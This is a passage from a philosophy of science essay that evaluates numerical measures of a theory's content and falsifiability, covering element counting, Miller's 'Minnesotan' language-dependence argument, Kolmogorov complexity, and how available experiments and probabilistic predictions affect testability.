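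Adding the weights of false elements also suits falsifiability better than subtracting them. *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* discusses what critics call the child's play objection to some measures of truthlikeness. If a stronger false theory were always closer to the truth, we could improve any false theory by adding another falsehood. That is absurd for truthlikeness, but adding a falsehood should increase a theory's falsifiability, because the extra false claim makes the theory easier to refute.

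A contradiction still gets a high score. Cevolani and Schurz give it a truthlikeness of −(n + 1)/n, which is −4/3 with three atomic sentences. Its content is therefore 4/3, compared with 1 for a complete description of the weather. As with cont, we have to check for consistency separately.

### Scores that depend on the facts

More seriously, the table shows that a forecast's content depends on the actual weather. The content of "hot or rainy" is 1/9 if the day is hot and rainy but 1/18 if it is hot and dry, although the statement and the weather that would refute it are the same. "Hot if and only if rainy" has twice as much content when it is false as when it is true. Nobody could therefore work out the content of either forecast the day before.

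The ranking of two theories can also change with the facts. If the day is hot, rainy and still, "hot or rainy" scores 1/9 and "rainy or windy" scores 1/18. If it is cold, rainy and windy, the scores are reversed. So we cannot save the measure by using it only to compare theories.

This should not happen by Vignero and Wenmackers' own standard. They write that a theory's truth does not matter for how falsifiable it is compared with others, and that this is "exactly as it should be". The facts affect the result through the fraction *v*/*k*, which makes sense for truthlikeness. If the day is hot and rainy, "hot or rainy" describes it better than "hot or dry". But informativeness should not depend on how well the description fits the facts.

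A second problem is that the formula violates the basic requirement that no theory should rank below its own consequences. Vignero and Wenmackers offer a proof, which relies on a theorem by Schurz and Weingartner, that the requirement holds for true theories. Even a sound proof of this would not be enough, because a measure of falsifiability has to work for false theories too. But the requirement also fails for true theories, and six atomic sentences are enough to give a counterexample. Suppose a day is hot, rainy, windy, cloudy, humid and foggy.

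1. "Hot or dry" is true and has one element with two literals, one of them true. Its content is 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/72, or about 0.0139.
2. "Hot or dry, or else windy, cloudy, humid and foggy" follows from "hot or dry", so it is weaker. Its elements are "hot or dry or windy" and three others that have "cloudy", "humid" or "foggy" in place of "windy".
3. Each of these four elements has three literals, two of them true, and weighs 1/6 × 2/3 × 1/30 = 1/270. The content of the weaker statement is therefore 4/270, or about 0.0148.

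The weaker theory scores higher because each of its elements has a larger share of true literals, and there are four of them.

A simple repair is to drop the fraction *v*/*k* and give every element the weight that the formula gives to false ones. Scores then no longer depend on the facts: "hot or rainy" always scores 1/9 and "hot if and only if rainy" always scores 2/9. The counterexample also disappears, because "hot or dry" now scores 1/36 and the weaker statement scores 1/45. One would still have to prove that the repaired measure never ranks a theory below its consequences.

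### Counting partial information

Cevolani and Festa's measure of truthlikeness suggests another way to avoid dependence on the facts. It is based on how much information a theory gives about each atomic sentence, instead of on elements. If all worlds have equal weight, "hot" starts with a probability of 1/2. Given "hot or rainy", its probability is 2/3, because it is hot in two of the three remaining combinations. The measure doubles the increase of 1/6, so that a theory that settles whether it is hot gets 1. "Hot or rainy" therefore gives 1/3 of the information about "hot", 1/3 about "rainy" and none about "windy".

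*A partial consequence account of truthlikeness* measures truthlikeness by adding the information in favour of true literals, subtracting the information in favour of false ones and dividing by *n*. If we follow Vignero and Wenmackers and add the information for both true and false literals, "hot or rainy" gets 2/9 whatever the weather. But "hot if and only if rainy" gets 0, because it leaves the probabilities of "hot" and "rainy" at 1/2, even though a hot, dry day would refute it. Its consequence "hot or dry" gets 2/9, so this measure too can rank a theory below its own consequences.

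Cevolani and Festa point out that the truthlikeness measure has a similar feature. If the day is cold, rainy and windy, "cold or dry" scores 0 and the weaker "cold or dry or windy" scores about 0.05. They prove that their measure ranks theories exactly as an older one by Tichý and Graham Oddie does, which is based on the average similarity between the actual world and the worlds a theory allows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any average of this kind that always ranks a stronger truth above a weaker one must treat all falsehoods as worthless. Anyone who uses such averages must therefore give up either ranking truths by strength or the idea that a false theory can be closer to the truth than a tautology.

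### Irrelevant and unobservable claims

Counting only relevant elements solves just half of the tacking problem, which is that anyone can attach an irrelevant claim to a falsifiable theory. It excludes "hot or the Absolute is perfect" from the content of "hot". But "hot and the Absolute is perfect" has two relevant elements, and both count in full. In a language with three atomic sentences, the addition raises the content from 1/3 to 2/3, although no observation could refute the added claim. A consequence counts as relevant because of how it follows from the theory, whether or not any evidence bears on it.

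Vignero and Wenmackers could reply that falsifiability rises with content only when other things are equal, which they are not here because one of the claims is unobservable. The reply is fair, but it means that content alone does not measure falsifiability. They also do not specify which other things have to be equal.

One could instead count only the elements that consist entirely of observable terms. "Hot and the Absolute is perfect" then scores the same as "hot". "If the Absolute is perfect, this swan is white" scores 0, which is right, since no observation could refute that sentence by itself. Adding "the Absolute is perfect" gives the theory the element "this swan is white", and its score rises because finding that the swan is black would now refute it. This measure comes close to Popper's empirical content, but it again requires us to decide which terms are observable. It also still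 counts irrelevant observable claims, such as a remark about swans added to a theory of gravitation. Perhaps it should count them, because the addition makes the combined theory easier to refute, even if it doesn't make it a better theory of gravitation.

Romero uses relevance weights to measure how accurate a scientific statement is. The method breaks the statement into claims, scores each for accuracy and takes an average, with more weight on the claims that matter more to the problem. A claim of zero relevance doesn't change the average. We could adapt this to content by adding up the relevance weights of a theory's claims, so that a claim about the Absolute would add nothing to a theory of the weather. But the content of a theory would then depend on which problem someone had in mind. Romero also offers no unique method for choosing the weights, and applies the measure only to selected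 testable claims joined by "and", not to arbitrary formulas.

### Large vocabularies and universal laws

The weights depend on *n*, the number of atomic sentences in the language, so adding ones that a theory never uses can change its rank. For example, the forecast that at least three of "hot", "rainy", "windy" and "cloudy" will be true has six elements, one for each pair of these sentences, such as "hot or rainy". If all the atomic sentences in the language are true and there are only these four, the forecast scores 6/16 and "hot" scores 4/16. If we add four more true atomic sentences about other matters, the forecast scores 6/64 and "hot" scores 8/64, so "hot" now ranks higher, although the same weather would refute each forecast as before.

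The formula gives numbers only if *n* is finite. As *n* grows without limit, the score of any single claim goes to 0, so "hot" and "hot and rainy" have the same score in the limit. Without the division by *n* at the start of the formula, "hot" scores 1 and "hot and rainy" scores 2, however large the language is. But the score of "hot or rainy" still goes to 0, the score of a tautology.

The formula also does not cover "for every", which scientific laws use. One way to extend the method is to count one for the sentence "everything is white" itself, one for "something is white" and one for each thing named in the language. If the language has unlimited names, the total is again infinite.

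In a finite world, we can write a law out as a list of claims about each thing and apply the formula unchanged. Suppose there are *N* things, and for each thing the language has one atomic sentence that it is a raven and another that it is black, so it has 2*N* atomic sentences in all. "All ravens are black" then has *N* elements, one for each thing: "this is not a raven, or it is black". Each weighs at most 1/(2*N*) × 1/(2*N*), so the law scores at most 1/(4*N*). But "The first thing is black", a single literal, scores 1/(2*N*).

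So on this measure, "the first thing is black" has at least twice as much content as "all ravens are black", whether there are ten things in the world or a million. Dropping the fraction *v*/*k* does not help, because the law's score is then exactly 1/(4*N*). But in a world of a million things, a white raven anywhere would refute the law, while only the first thing could refute the claim about its colour.

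## Does the amount of content depend on the language?

All the numerical measures so far count possible worlds, parameters or relevant elements, and the count depends on the language used to state the theory. In the earlier example, adding four atomic sentences about other matters made "hot" overtake a forecast that had outranked it. A language can also divide the possibilities more finely, take different terms as basic, or measure a quantity on a different scale. Each of these changes can reverse the ranking of two theories, unless they are ranked by which one implies the other.

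### Finer and coarser languages

The *granularity* of a language is how finely it divides up the possibilities. Suppose we give equal weight to each possibility a language distinguishes. If the language distinguishes only "hot" and "not hot", "It is hot" excludes one possibility out of two, so its cont is 1/2. If the language distinguishes cold, mild and hot days, the same sentence excludes two possibilities out of three, so its cont is 2/3. Measured in bits, its content rises from 1 to about 1.58. The same weather would refute the sentence in both languages.

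The change matters more when we compare two forecasts. Here are the scores of "hot" and "dry" as we add words to the language, with every combination weighted equally.

| Terms for temperature | Terms for rain | cont of "hot" | cont of "dry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, not hot | dry, rainy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| cold, mild, hot | dry, rainy | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| cold, mild, hot | dry, drizzle, rain, downpour | 2/3 | 3/4 |

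The forecasts start level, then "hot" has more content, and then "dry" does.

We could try to prevent this by keeping the old weights, but a forecast's score would then depend on which vocabulary a community started with, and that has nothing to do with how easy the forecast is to refute. When "not hot" splits into "cold" and "mild", each could get 1/4, so that "hot" keeps its score of 1/2. But suppose another community has always used "cold", "mild" and "hot" with equal weights. In its language "hot" scores 2/3, and it will still score 2/3 if the community later merges "cold" and "mild". The two communities could end up with the same vocabulary and still give "hot" different scores.

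Element counting is also sensitive to vocabulary on unrelated subjects. If a day is hot and rainy, "hot or rainy" has 1/*n* of the content of "hot", where *n* is the number of atomic sentences in the language. A meteorologist who starts with three atomic sentences and adds 97 about birds reduces that share from a third to a hundredth. Cont does not have this defect, because "hot or rainy" excludes half as many worlds as "hot" no matter how many atomic sentences about birds are added.

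### Rainy or Minnesotan

In 1974 David Miller, who had just helped to refute Popper's definition of closeness to the truth, published an example that became the standard illustration of language dependence. It starts from the language with three basic terms, "hot", "rainy" and "windy". Miller defined two new kinds of weather:

- A day is *Minnesotan* if it is hot if and only if it is rainy. Hot, rainy days and cold, dry days are Minnesotan.
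- A day is *Arizonan* if it is hot if and only if it is windy. Hot, windy days and cold, still days are Arizonan.

A second language has "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" as its basic terms. It can describe the same eight kinds of day as the first language. For example, a cold, rainy and windy day is cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan.

Suppose the day is hot, rainy and windy, which makes it Minnesotan and Arizonan too. The table compares the content of five statements.

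| Statement | Element counting with "hot", "rainy", "windy" | Element counting with "hot", "Minnesotan", "Arizonan" | cont in either language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/2 |
| Minnesotan | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Rainy and windy | 2/3 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Minnesotan and Arizonan | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Hot, rainy and windy | 1 | 1 | 7/8 |

In the ordinary language, "rainy" is a single literal and scores 1/3, while "Minnesotan" means "hot if and only if rainy" and its two elements together score 1/9. In Miller's language, "Minnesotan" is the single literal and scores 1/3, while "rainy" means "hot if and only if Minnesotan" and scores 1/9. Which statement is more informative therefore depends on the language. Dropping the fraction of true literals from the formula solved two other problems with element counting, but it does not solve this one. The scores become 1/3 and 2/9, and they still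 swap when the language changes.

A speaker of Miller's language can define "rainy" using "hot" and "Minnesotan", just as we define "Minnesotan" using "hot" and "rainy". A day is Minnesotan exactly when it is either hot and rainy or cold and not rainy, and it is rainy exactly when it is either hot and Minnesotan or cold and not Minnesotan. So if we object that "Minnesotan" is only an abbreviation for a compound, the speaker can make the same objection to "rainy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from this "perfect symmetry" that any objection to Miller's language has to rest on something other than logic.

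Miller's own target was truthlikeness. Suppose again that the day is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster predicted a cold, rainy and windy day, and another predicted a cold, dry and still one. In ordinary language, the first forecaster made one mistake and the second made three. In Miller's language, the first predicted "cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan", which is wrong three times, and the second predicted "cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan", which is wrong once.

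Miller showed in 1975 that the same thing happens with numbers. Suppose the day's highest temperature is 20°C and its lowest is 10°C. Anna predicts 22 and 12, and Ben predicts 21 and 9, so Ben is closer on both. Now describe the day by the gap between the two temperatures and by the sum of the highest temperature and that gap. The true values are 10 and 30. Anna's predictions become 10 and 32, and Ben's become 12 and 33, so Anna is closer on both. Neither pair of quantities is more complete than the other, because we can calculate each pair from the other.

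Branden Fitelson's *Accuracy, Language Dependence, and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* (2012) applies a variant of Miller's argument to the accuracy of degrees of belief. The philosopher James Joyce had appealed to this notion of accuracy to argue that degrees of belief should obey the probability calculus, and Fitelson finds a potential problem for that defence.

In the table, cont does not depend on the language because all eight worlds have equal weight, and translation only gives them new names. With unequal weights, it can. On Laplace's assumption that every proportion of white swans is equally likely, "all ten swans are white" carries about 3.5 bits, and "the first nine swans are white and the tenth is not" carries about 6.8. Call a swan *blite* if it is among the first nine and white, or if it is the tenth and not white. "The first nine swans are white and the tenth is not" now becomes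 "all ten swans are blite". Someone who assumes instead that every proportion of blite swans is equally likely will assign about 3.5 bits to this statement and about 6.8 to "all ten swans are white".

"Blite" is a relative of "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. To choose weights that let us learn from experience, we have to assume that certain predicates persist from case to case, and logic does not determine which.

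### Length, area or volume

Many scientific claims are about quantities, and a language has no smallest possibilities to count when it describes them. We can still measure what share of a range a claim excludes, but that share depends on the scale we use for the quantity.

Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and someone claims that the next cube will have a side of at most 1 cm. They could make the same claim by saying that each face will have an area of at most 1 cm², or that the volume will be at most 1 cm³.

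| Quantity | Possible range | Share excluded | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0 to 2 cm | 1/2 | 1 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 3/4 | 2 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 7/8 | 3 |

The ranking of two claims by content can also depend on the scale. "The side will be more than 1.2 cm" excludes 60% of the range of lengths, so by length it has more content than "the side will be at most 1 cm". By volume it has much less. A cube with a side of 1.2 cm has a volume of 1.728 cm³, so the claim excludes only about 22% of the range of volumes.

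Changing the unit, for example to inches, leaves every share in the table the same, because it multiplies all lengths by the same number. Changes such as cubing do alter the shares, because they stretch some parts of the range more than others. We can't choose between side and volume by asking which is the "real" quantity, since both are equally real properties of a cube.

Popper made a similar point with the statements "All adult men are more than two feet high" and "All adult men are less than nine feet high". He noted that any numerical comparison of their content has to use some scale for height. If the conceivable heights run from 1 foot to 10, each statement excludes one foot out of nine on an ordinary scale, so the two have equal content. But on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the heights from 1 foot to 2 take up about 30% of the range and those from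 9 feet to 10 less than 5%, so the first statement has over six times as much content. Popper added that a measure for a language with only yes-or-no properties may look obvious but is no more a product of pure logic than the others.

### What every language agrees on

One theory implies another if it excludes every world that the other excludes. Translation changes how the worlds are described but not which worlds each theory allows, so it cannot change which theories imply which others. "Hot and rainy" implies "hot", and so does its translation, "hot and Minnesotan". "The side is at most 1 cm" implies "the side is at most 1.5 cm", and the first theory excludes at least as large a share of the range as the second whether we measure lengths, areas or volumes. Translation between equivalent languages also preserves which theories are tautologies, which are contradictions and which conflict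 with each other.

To see whether a measure can keep anything more than this, suppose first that we allow only equally fine languages. With three yes-or-no facts, 840 sets of three basic terms can describe all eight worlds, if we count a term and its negation as the same choice. Miller's language uses one of these sets.

1. Take any two theories that exclude the same number of worlds, such as "rainy" and "Minnesotan".
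2. In one of these languages, the second theory has exactly the form that the first has in the original language. "Minnesotan", for example, becomes a single basic term.
3. If a measure looks only at how a theory is built from basic terms, it must give the second theory in the new language the score that it gave the first in the old one.
4. If the measure also gives each theory the same score in every equivalent language, the two theories must have the same score throughout.

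Such a measure can therefore depend only on how many worlds a theory excludes. Element counting was attractive because it counted the separate claims within a theory. It could be made independent of the basic terms only by giving this up, which would make it a version of cont.

If we also allow finer languages, the ranking of theories by the number of worlds they exclude depends on the language too. Suppose that neither of two theories implies the other. Then each theory excludes some world that the other allows. We can make either theory exclude more worlds in total by choosing a language that divides the world it alone excludes into enough finer ones, as happened with "hot" and "dry". But if one theory implies the other, it excludes everything the other excludes, however finely we divide the worlds. So the only ranking that every such refinement preserves is Popper's ranking by inclusion,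 which achieves this by leaving many pairs unranked.

Research on truthlikeness has the same limit. Miller's argument might lead someone to conclude that no false description of the world is more like the true one than any other, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as an extreme view that a general argument from language dependence might support. If we then define a theory's distance from the truth as the average distance of the worlds it allows, every false theory is as far away as possible. A true theory that allows *k* equally weighted worlds is at a distance of (*k* − 1)/*k*, so true theories are closer to the truth the more they exclude. Once we remove everything that might depend on the language, closeness to the truth depends on little more than whether a theory is true and how logically strong it is.

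### Accepting that content is relative

One might respond that content, like motion, is always relative to something. Popper's second method of comparison, which counts the reports needed to refute a theory, already works this way, because it fixes a form of report to suit the theories being compared. Popper used the term *field* for the class of all reports of that form and everything built by joining them with "and".

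In the weather example, the method gives a clear answer, but the answer depends on what the reports are about. If they are about heat, rain and wind, one report that the day is dry refutes "rainy", while refuting "Minnesotan" takes two, for example that the day is hot and that it is dry. If the reports are instead about whether the day is hot, whether it is Minnesotan and whether it is Arizonan, one report can refute "Minnesotan", while refuting "rainy" takes two. These results don't contradict each other, just as a car's speed relative to the road doesn't contradict its speed relative to another car.

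Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, defends a similar view of truthlikeness against Miller. On this view the scores depend on a system of basic concepts, and we must put two theories into the same system before comparing them. The scores do not depend on language in the ordinary sense. An English and a Czech sentence that express the same forecast get the same score, because the calculation applies to what they express. Raclavský compares Miller's demand to requiring that the distance to an object be the same number in metres and in yards. *Verisimilitude Vindicated*, a later reply in the same dispute, also scores each forecast relative to a system of concepts.

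Raclavský is right that we should not compare scores from different systems. But the analogy with metres and yards understates the problem. Switching from metres to yards never changes which of two objects is closer, whereas the choice between "rainy" and "Minnesotan" does change which of two theories says more, even when both theories are in the same system. The choice of scale for the cube is a better comparison, and we do have reason to be dissatisfied with that choice.

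Miller has never accepted the relative view. In 1974 he held that judgments of truthlikeness must be independent of language, just as truth is. *Thirty Years of Language Dependence*, his later survey of the dispute, discusses the description of language dependence as "the canonical objection" to all theories of truthlikeness. Miller complains there that the objection has done little to make language-dependent definitions less popular, and that many authors have persuaded themselves that it has little substance.

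The objection is more serious for some uses of the measure than for others. It is damaging for someone who wants to show that science as a whole approaches the truth, because the direction of progress would depend on the vocabulary. A scientist choosing between two theories for a particular purpose often already has a vocabulary and can accept an answer relative to it. Falsifiability seems to lie between these cases. "Rainy" and "Minnesotan" each conflict with half of the eight kinds of day, and no choice of words changes which days those are, so it is odd to call one of them more falsifiable merely because of the terms we started from. But if the testers have a rain gauge and no thermometer, "rainy" is easier to refute because of their instruments, not their vocabulary.

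Element counting is relative in the same way, because it starts from a chosen set of atomic sentences. Schurz and Weingartner criticised a rival approach, which starts from distances between worlds, because there are many ways of extending the distances to theories and "apparently no objective way to decide between them". Much the same criticism applies to their own approach, since there are 840 sets of basic terms for three facts about the weather and logic provides no way to decide between them.

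### Basic terms that nature supplies

We could avoid this dependence on language if some terms were basic in reality and not just in a language. On this view, "hot", "rainy" and "windy" stand for genuine properties, while "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" are artificial combinations. Some philosophers who believe in genuine properties think there are few of them, so most of the predicates we can define do not stand for one. David Armstrong thought that science has to discover which predicates do, and that the basic terms of our best fundamental physics are our best guess.

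This answers Miller's example in principle, but it is little help to someone who needs a score now. "Hot" and "rainy" are unlikely to appear in a fundamental physical theory, so by Armstrong's standard the ordinary language may be no better than Miller's. And we cannot calculate a theory's content until we know which terms are genuine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this difficulty for estimates of truthlikeness. It suggests that if we have evidence about which properties are genuine, such as whether they take part in causal relations, we can give each candidate set of terms a probability and average the scores, weighted by those probabilities.

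For example, suppose we are 80% confident that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" are the genuine terms and 20% confident that Miller's are. On a hot, rainy and windy day, the average element-counting score is about 0.29 for "rainy" and 0.16 for "Minnesotan", which ranks them as most people would. But averaging loses one advantage of element counting, which is that two people who disagree about the probabilities still agree about the content.

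Scorzato (2012), in *On The Role Of Simplicity In Science*, gives a further reason for doubt. Science often advances by discovering new kinds of thing and new languages that may look strange at first. His examples are Einstein's revision of the concept of time and the description of particles in terms of quarks. Allowing only the terms that seemed natural in 1900 would have put later theories like these at a disadvantage. This objection is strongest against relying on what seems natural to us now. Armstrong could accept it, since he expected science to revise its list, but then nobody can use the list until science has finished.

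In 1978 Tichý replied to Miller by denying that the two languages are translations of each other. He treated possible worlds as points in a space and called two worlds *adjacent* if they differ in only one basic term.

1. In the ordinary language, the hot, rainy and windy world is adjacent to the cold, rainy and windy one.
2. In Miller's language, the corresponding descriptions are "hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan" and "cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan". These differ in three terms, so the worlds they describe are not adjacent.
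3. If both translations were exact, the same two worlds would be both adjacent and not adjacent. At least one of the translations therefore fails.

The argument assumes that a possibility is partly defined by its neighbours, so a world in one space cannot be the same as a world in another if their neighbours differ. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors made the related proposal that genuine properties occupy *convex* regions of a space, meaning regions that contain everything lying between any two of their points. "Rainy" is convex in the ordinary space. "Minnesotan" is not, because hot, rainy weather and cold, dry weather are both Minnesotan, but the hot, dry weather between them is not. In the space built from Miller's terms, however, "Minnesotan" is convex and "rainy" is not. We can therefore use convexity to judge which properties suit a given space, but we still have to choose the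 space.

Denying translation also has a serious drawback. Physicists can formulate classical mechanics with mass and position as basic, or with mass and momentum, and they usually regard these as the same theory. On Tichý's view they might be different theories that we cannot compare directly. The reply also seems irrelevant to falsifiability, because readings from a thermometer, a rain gauge and a wind gauge will refute "hot, rainy and windy" and "hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan" on exactly the same days, whether or not the two express the same proposition.

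### Kolmogorov complexity and measurable terms

Computer science has a theorem that seems to offer what the philosophers were looking for. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a text is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros in a row have a low complexity, because a short program can print them, while a million random digits need a program about as long as the list itself. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. But the *invariance theorem* limits how much it depends on it. For any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant *c* such that, for every text *x*,

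|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where K_U(x) is the complexity of *x* in the language U. The proof is short. Any program in V also runs in U if we put an interpreter in front of it, which is a program in U that carries out instructions written in V. The shortest program in U is therefore at most as long as the shortest program in V plus the interpreter. The same reasoning works in the other direction, and *c* is the length of the longer interpreter.

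Program lengths can also supply weights for possible worlds. If each bit in the shortest description of a world halves that world's weight, the information in a complete description is roughly its Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the programming language then changes the content of a complete description by no more than about *c* bits. Ray Solomonoff, one of the three founders of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, introduced probabilities of this kind.

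The limit is useful only when *c* is small compared with the differences that interest us. Suppose the interpreter takes 10,000 bits. For a billion bits of data, that is one part in 100,000, and the choice of language hardly matters. But if one theory takes 3,000 bits to state in U and its rival takes 5,000, the order could be reversed in V without violating the theorem. For the weather, where "rainy" and "Minnesotan" differ by a few bits at most, the theorem doesn't help. Scorzato likewise argues that Kolmogorov complexity is well suited to studying a growing body of data in a fixed language, but cannot compare theories that are each stated in their own preferred language when the data are fixed. One can make any theory short by designing a language with a one-letter name for it.

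We might exclude such languages by requiring that the programming language be simple or natural, but that leads back to the problem of natural terms. Kolmogorov complexity also measures how long a theory takes to state rather than its content. "Hot, rainy or windy" is longer than "hot" but excludes far less.

Scorzato's own remedy for one-letter theories is to require that a theory be connected to concepts that people can measure. A theory may use any terms in its basic principles, but if those terms are not measurable, the definitions needed to get measurable concepts from them add to its complexity. In the paper's main example, a ball moves around a chaotic billiard table, where tiny differences in how the ball starts quickly grow into large ones. The concepts that would naturally make the theory extremely short are provably unmeasurable, so we cannot use them to make it trivially short.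 Scorzato takes this to suggest that theories with sufficiently complex consequences resist such shortening in any language, which would explain why scientists often agree about which of two theories is simpler.

This restriction is more promising than naturalness because we can check it by asking what instruments can do. But it works only for theories with rich consequences, and it concerns simplicity rather than content. Scorzato concedes that it does not rule out "all emeralds are grue". It does not rule out Miller's language either, since anyone with a thermometer and a rain gauge can tell whether a day is Minnesotan.

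## What do the available experiments add, and what if a theory predicts only probabilities?

How easily people can refute a theory depends on what the theory rules out and which tests they can carry out. The tests matter even more when a theory predicts only probabilities, because there may be no observation that strictly contradicts it.

Suppose someone claims that a coin is fair, meaning that each toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, whatever happened on the other tosses. Almost nobody would still believe this after 1,000 heads in a row, but a fair coin can produce that sequence. Its probability is 1 divided by a number with 302 digits, the same as for every other sequence of 1,000 tosses. No report of a finite number of tosses contradicts the claim, so by Popper's definition the claim has no potential falsifiers among such reports.

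Some probabilistic theories do rule out outcomes. The claim that a lottery machine draws the numbers from 1 to 49 with equal probability gives 50 a probability of 0, so drawing a single 50 would refute it. The pundits who forecast the stock index could likewise give a probability of 0 to every value outside a fixed range, instead of using bell curves, which never reach 0.

### Which tests are allowed

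Vignero and Wenmackers imagine an opaque bag with three marbles in it, either two black and one white or two white and one black. Someone claims that two are black. If we can only draw one marble at a time and must put it back, no number of draws can strictly refute the claim. Ten white marbles in a row have a probability of about 1 in 59,000 if the claim is true and about 1 in 58 if it is false, so they are strong evidence against it, but they are possible either way. If we can empty the bag, a single look will show whether the claim is true.

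We could measure a coin's shape and weight, but finding it lopsided would contradict "this coin is fair" only if we assume something about how lopsided coins fall. We need a similar assumption if we empty the bag to test a claim about the probability of drawing a black marble. Emptying it shows how many marbles are black, but the probability also depends on whether the person drawing favours some marbles over others.

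Their other example involves a demigod who can do infinitely many experiments in a finite time. A jar contains infinitely many marbles, each with a different whole number on it, and the hypothesis is that exactly one whole number is missing. We could draw marbles for the rest of our lives without refuting this, because any number we have not yet drawn might be in the jar or be the missing one. The demigod can draw every marble and check. But even the demigod could not prove that all ravens are black, because some ravens do not exist yet.

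These cases are far-fetched, but Vignero and Wenmackers use them to show that we usually have a particular set of tests in mind when we call something falsifiable. They also mention a physical theory that could be tested only with a particle accelerator the size of the solar system. It is falsifiable in principle, but nobody will ever refute it, so a useful degree of falsifiability has to account for practical limits.

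### Two ways of dividing up the outcomes

Vignero and Wenmackers follow the philosopher Peter Milne, who in 1995 treated an experiment as a division of the possibilities into a finite number of outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. For example, a thermometer with a mark every five degrees divides the possible temperatures into five-degree bands. A theory's language also divides the possibilities, at its own level of detail. Vignero and Wenmackers require a degree of falsifiability to depend on both divisions.

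Suppose three forecasters predict tomorrow's highest temperature, and we can measure it only with thermometers that run from 0°C to 40°C. One thermometer is divided into 8 bands of five degrees and the other into 40 bands of one degree.

| Forecast | Five-degree bands that would refute it | One-degree bands that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20°C and below 22°C | 7 of 8 | 38 of 40 |
| At least 18°C and below 22°C | 6 of 8 | 36 of 40 |
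| At least 20°C and below 25°C | 7 of 8 | 35 of 40 |

The forecast of 20 to 22 is more informative than the forecast of 20 to 25, but it is no easier to refute with the coarse thermometer. The extra precision makes refutation easier only with an instrument that can detect it. The forecast of 18 to 22 is also narrower than the forecast of 20 to 25, but fewer of the coarse thermometer's possible readings would refute it, because it straddles the mark at 20. With the fine thermometer, more of the possible readings would refute the forecast of 18 to 22 than the forecast of 20 to 25.

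The instrument therefore divides the outcomes in a way that does not come from anyone's vocabulary. Some arbitrary choices remain, since counting bands treats them all as equal, and a thermometer with closer marks at one end would give different counts. Vignero and Wenmackers state their requirement but do not propose a formula that meets it.

Real instruments also make errors, which Vignero and Wenmackers suggest representing by a further probability distribution. Suppose a theory implies that the temperature is exactly 20°C, and the thermometer's errors follow a bell curve. Every possible reading then has some probability, so no reading strictly refutes the theory. Most scientific tests are probabilistic in this sense, even when the theory being tested is not.

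Two theories can also be equally testable with the experiments available at a given time. Vignero and Wenmackers call theories *empirically equivalent* relative to a set of experiments if every experiment in the set that can decide one can also decide the other. Their example is Bohmian mechanics, which is deterministic, and spontaneous collapse theories, which involve chance. Present experiments cannot distinguish these two approaches to quantum mechanics, but more precise experiments might. Taken literally, the definition makes "it will rain tomorrow" equivalent to "it will be dry tomorrow", because the same observation decides both. It works better as a definition of when two theories are equally testable than of when they make the same predictions.

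### Four classes of theory

To compare deterministic and probabilistic theories, Vignero and Wenmackers adapt a classification that Thyssen and Wenmackers made in 2020 for the debate about free will. The examples in the table involve three coin tosses.

| Class | What the theory specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, deterministic | The one outcome that will occur | "The tosses will be heads, tails, heads" |
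| II, probabilistic | Every possible outcome and its probability | "The coin is fair", which gives each of the eight sequences 1/8 |
| III, with probability gaps | Every possible outcome, but not all the probabilities | "The three tosses will not all come out the same" |
| IV, with possibility gaps | Not even all the possible outcomes | "Anything can happen" |

According to Vignero and Wenmackers, informativeness mostly increases from Class IV to Class I. When present experiments cannot separate two theories but better ones could one day, the two recommend starting with the theory in the lower-numbered class. They recommend this because deterministic theories are the easiest to refute if false, and they quote the physicist John Wheeler's remark that "our whole problem is to make the mistakes as fast as possible". They do not think deterministic theories are more likely to be true.

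However, the classes are not reliably ordered by falsifiability. Three heads would strictly refute "the three tosses will not all come out the same", which is in Class III, but no result would strictly refute "the coin is fair", which is in Class II. Vignero and Wenmackers write that theories in Class III can accommodate any observed frequencies. That is true of a theory with unconstrained adjustable parameters, but they also put statements like "all ravens are black" in Class III, and a single white raven would refute that statement.

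Their advice about Class IV is more convincing. Adding "unless something unforeseen happens" to a theory makes it much harder to refute, so they recommend that scientists who want to admit this possibility do so in a comment about the theory, not in the theory itself.

### Resolution and spread

A probabilistic theory's *resolution* (how finely it divides the outcomes) and *spread* (how evenly it distributes probability over them) both affect how easy the theory is to test, and they can vary independently.

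Vignero and Wenmackers compare a theory that gives each of 100 cells a probability of 0.01 with a theory that gives each of 10 larger cells, made up of ten small ones, a probability of 0.1. The 100-cell theory is more informative because it implies the 10-cell theory but is not implied by it. We can picture the small cells as 100 slots where a ball can come to rest. Suppose we roll 1,000 balls and 100 of them land in each group of ten slots, but always in the first slot of the group. The 10-cell theory fits perfectly, but the 100-cell theory fits badly because it predicts about ten balls in each slot and 90 of the slots are empty.

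Higher resolution therefore gives observers more ways to find a theory wrong. Spreading probability evenly over the outcomes has the opposite effect. Suppose another theory about the 100 slots gives slot 1 a probability of 0.901 and each of the others 0.001. One ball in slot 57 counts heavily against this theory, but it counts against the even theory no more than a ball in any other slot would. Vignero and Wenmackers conclude that, other things being equal, a theory that gives all outcomes the same probability has the lowest degree of falsifiability in its class.

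This makes some pairs of theories hard to rank. Suppose a theory with ten cells gives the first a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. It has a lower resolution than the even theory with 100 cells, but a much narrower spread. The ten-cell theory is riskier if we can roll only one ball, but with 10,000 rolls the even theory can fail in many ways that the ten-cell theory cannot, because only the even theory makes a claim about every slot.

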